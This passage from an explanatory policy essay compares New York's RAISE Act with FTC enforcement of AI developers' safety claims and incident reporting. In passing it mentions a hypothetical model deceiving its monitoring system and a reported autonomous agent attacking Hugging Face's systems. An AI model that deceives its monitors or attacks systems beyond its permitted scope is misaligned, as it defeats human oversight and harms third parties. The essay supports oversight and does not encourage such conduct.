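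The two kinds of law also have different gaps. The imaginary developer wrote that its model "remains below" the threshold for biological weapons when the test suggested otherwise. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general could seek a penalty without showing that any customer cared about biological weapons, but the developer could avoid the penalty by proving that it wrote the sentence reasonably and in good faith. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, but good faith would be no defence. A settlement with the FTC could also bind the company for 20 years. New York's legislators stated that the act does not limit duties or remedies under other laws, so a developer can't argue in New York that obeying the act protects it from a consumer protection case.

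Investigators can also use the reports to decide what to ask for. Suppose the same developer tells New York's new office, in a two-paragraph report, that on 3 March 2027 a model it was using internally deceived its monitoring system. The office must consider passing the report to the attorney general, who could then demand the transcript of that session, the alert, the name of whoever first opened it, and the full assessment behind the company's last quarterly summary. That demand would fit on one page, and the company would find it hard to argue that it was vague or burdensome. Without the report, investigators would have to ask for all security incidents over several years and then negotiate about samples.

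The FTC could also share records with New York under a promise of confidentiality. If its demand revealed a similar incident from January that the developer had never reported, New York's attorney general could use the record to seek a penalty for the missing report.

Voluntary promises are more useful to the FTC when they have dates. The six signers of September's White House accord have now agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, but a missed date is easy to prove. The FTC can also demand an auditor's working papers, which adds to the records it can get from someone other than the developer.

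These powers depend on someone filing the first report. Even if the New York and Illinois laws had been in force in July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified as a critical safety incident, in which case an investigator would have had to learn of it from the victim. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agent was its own.
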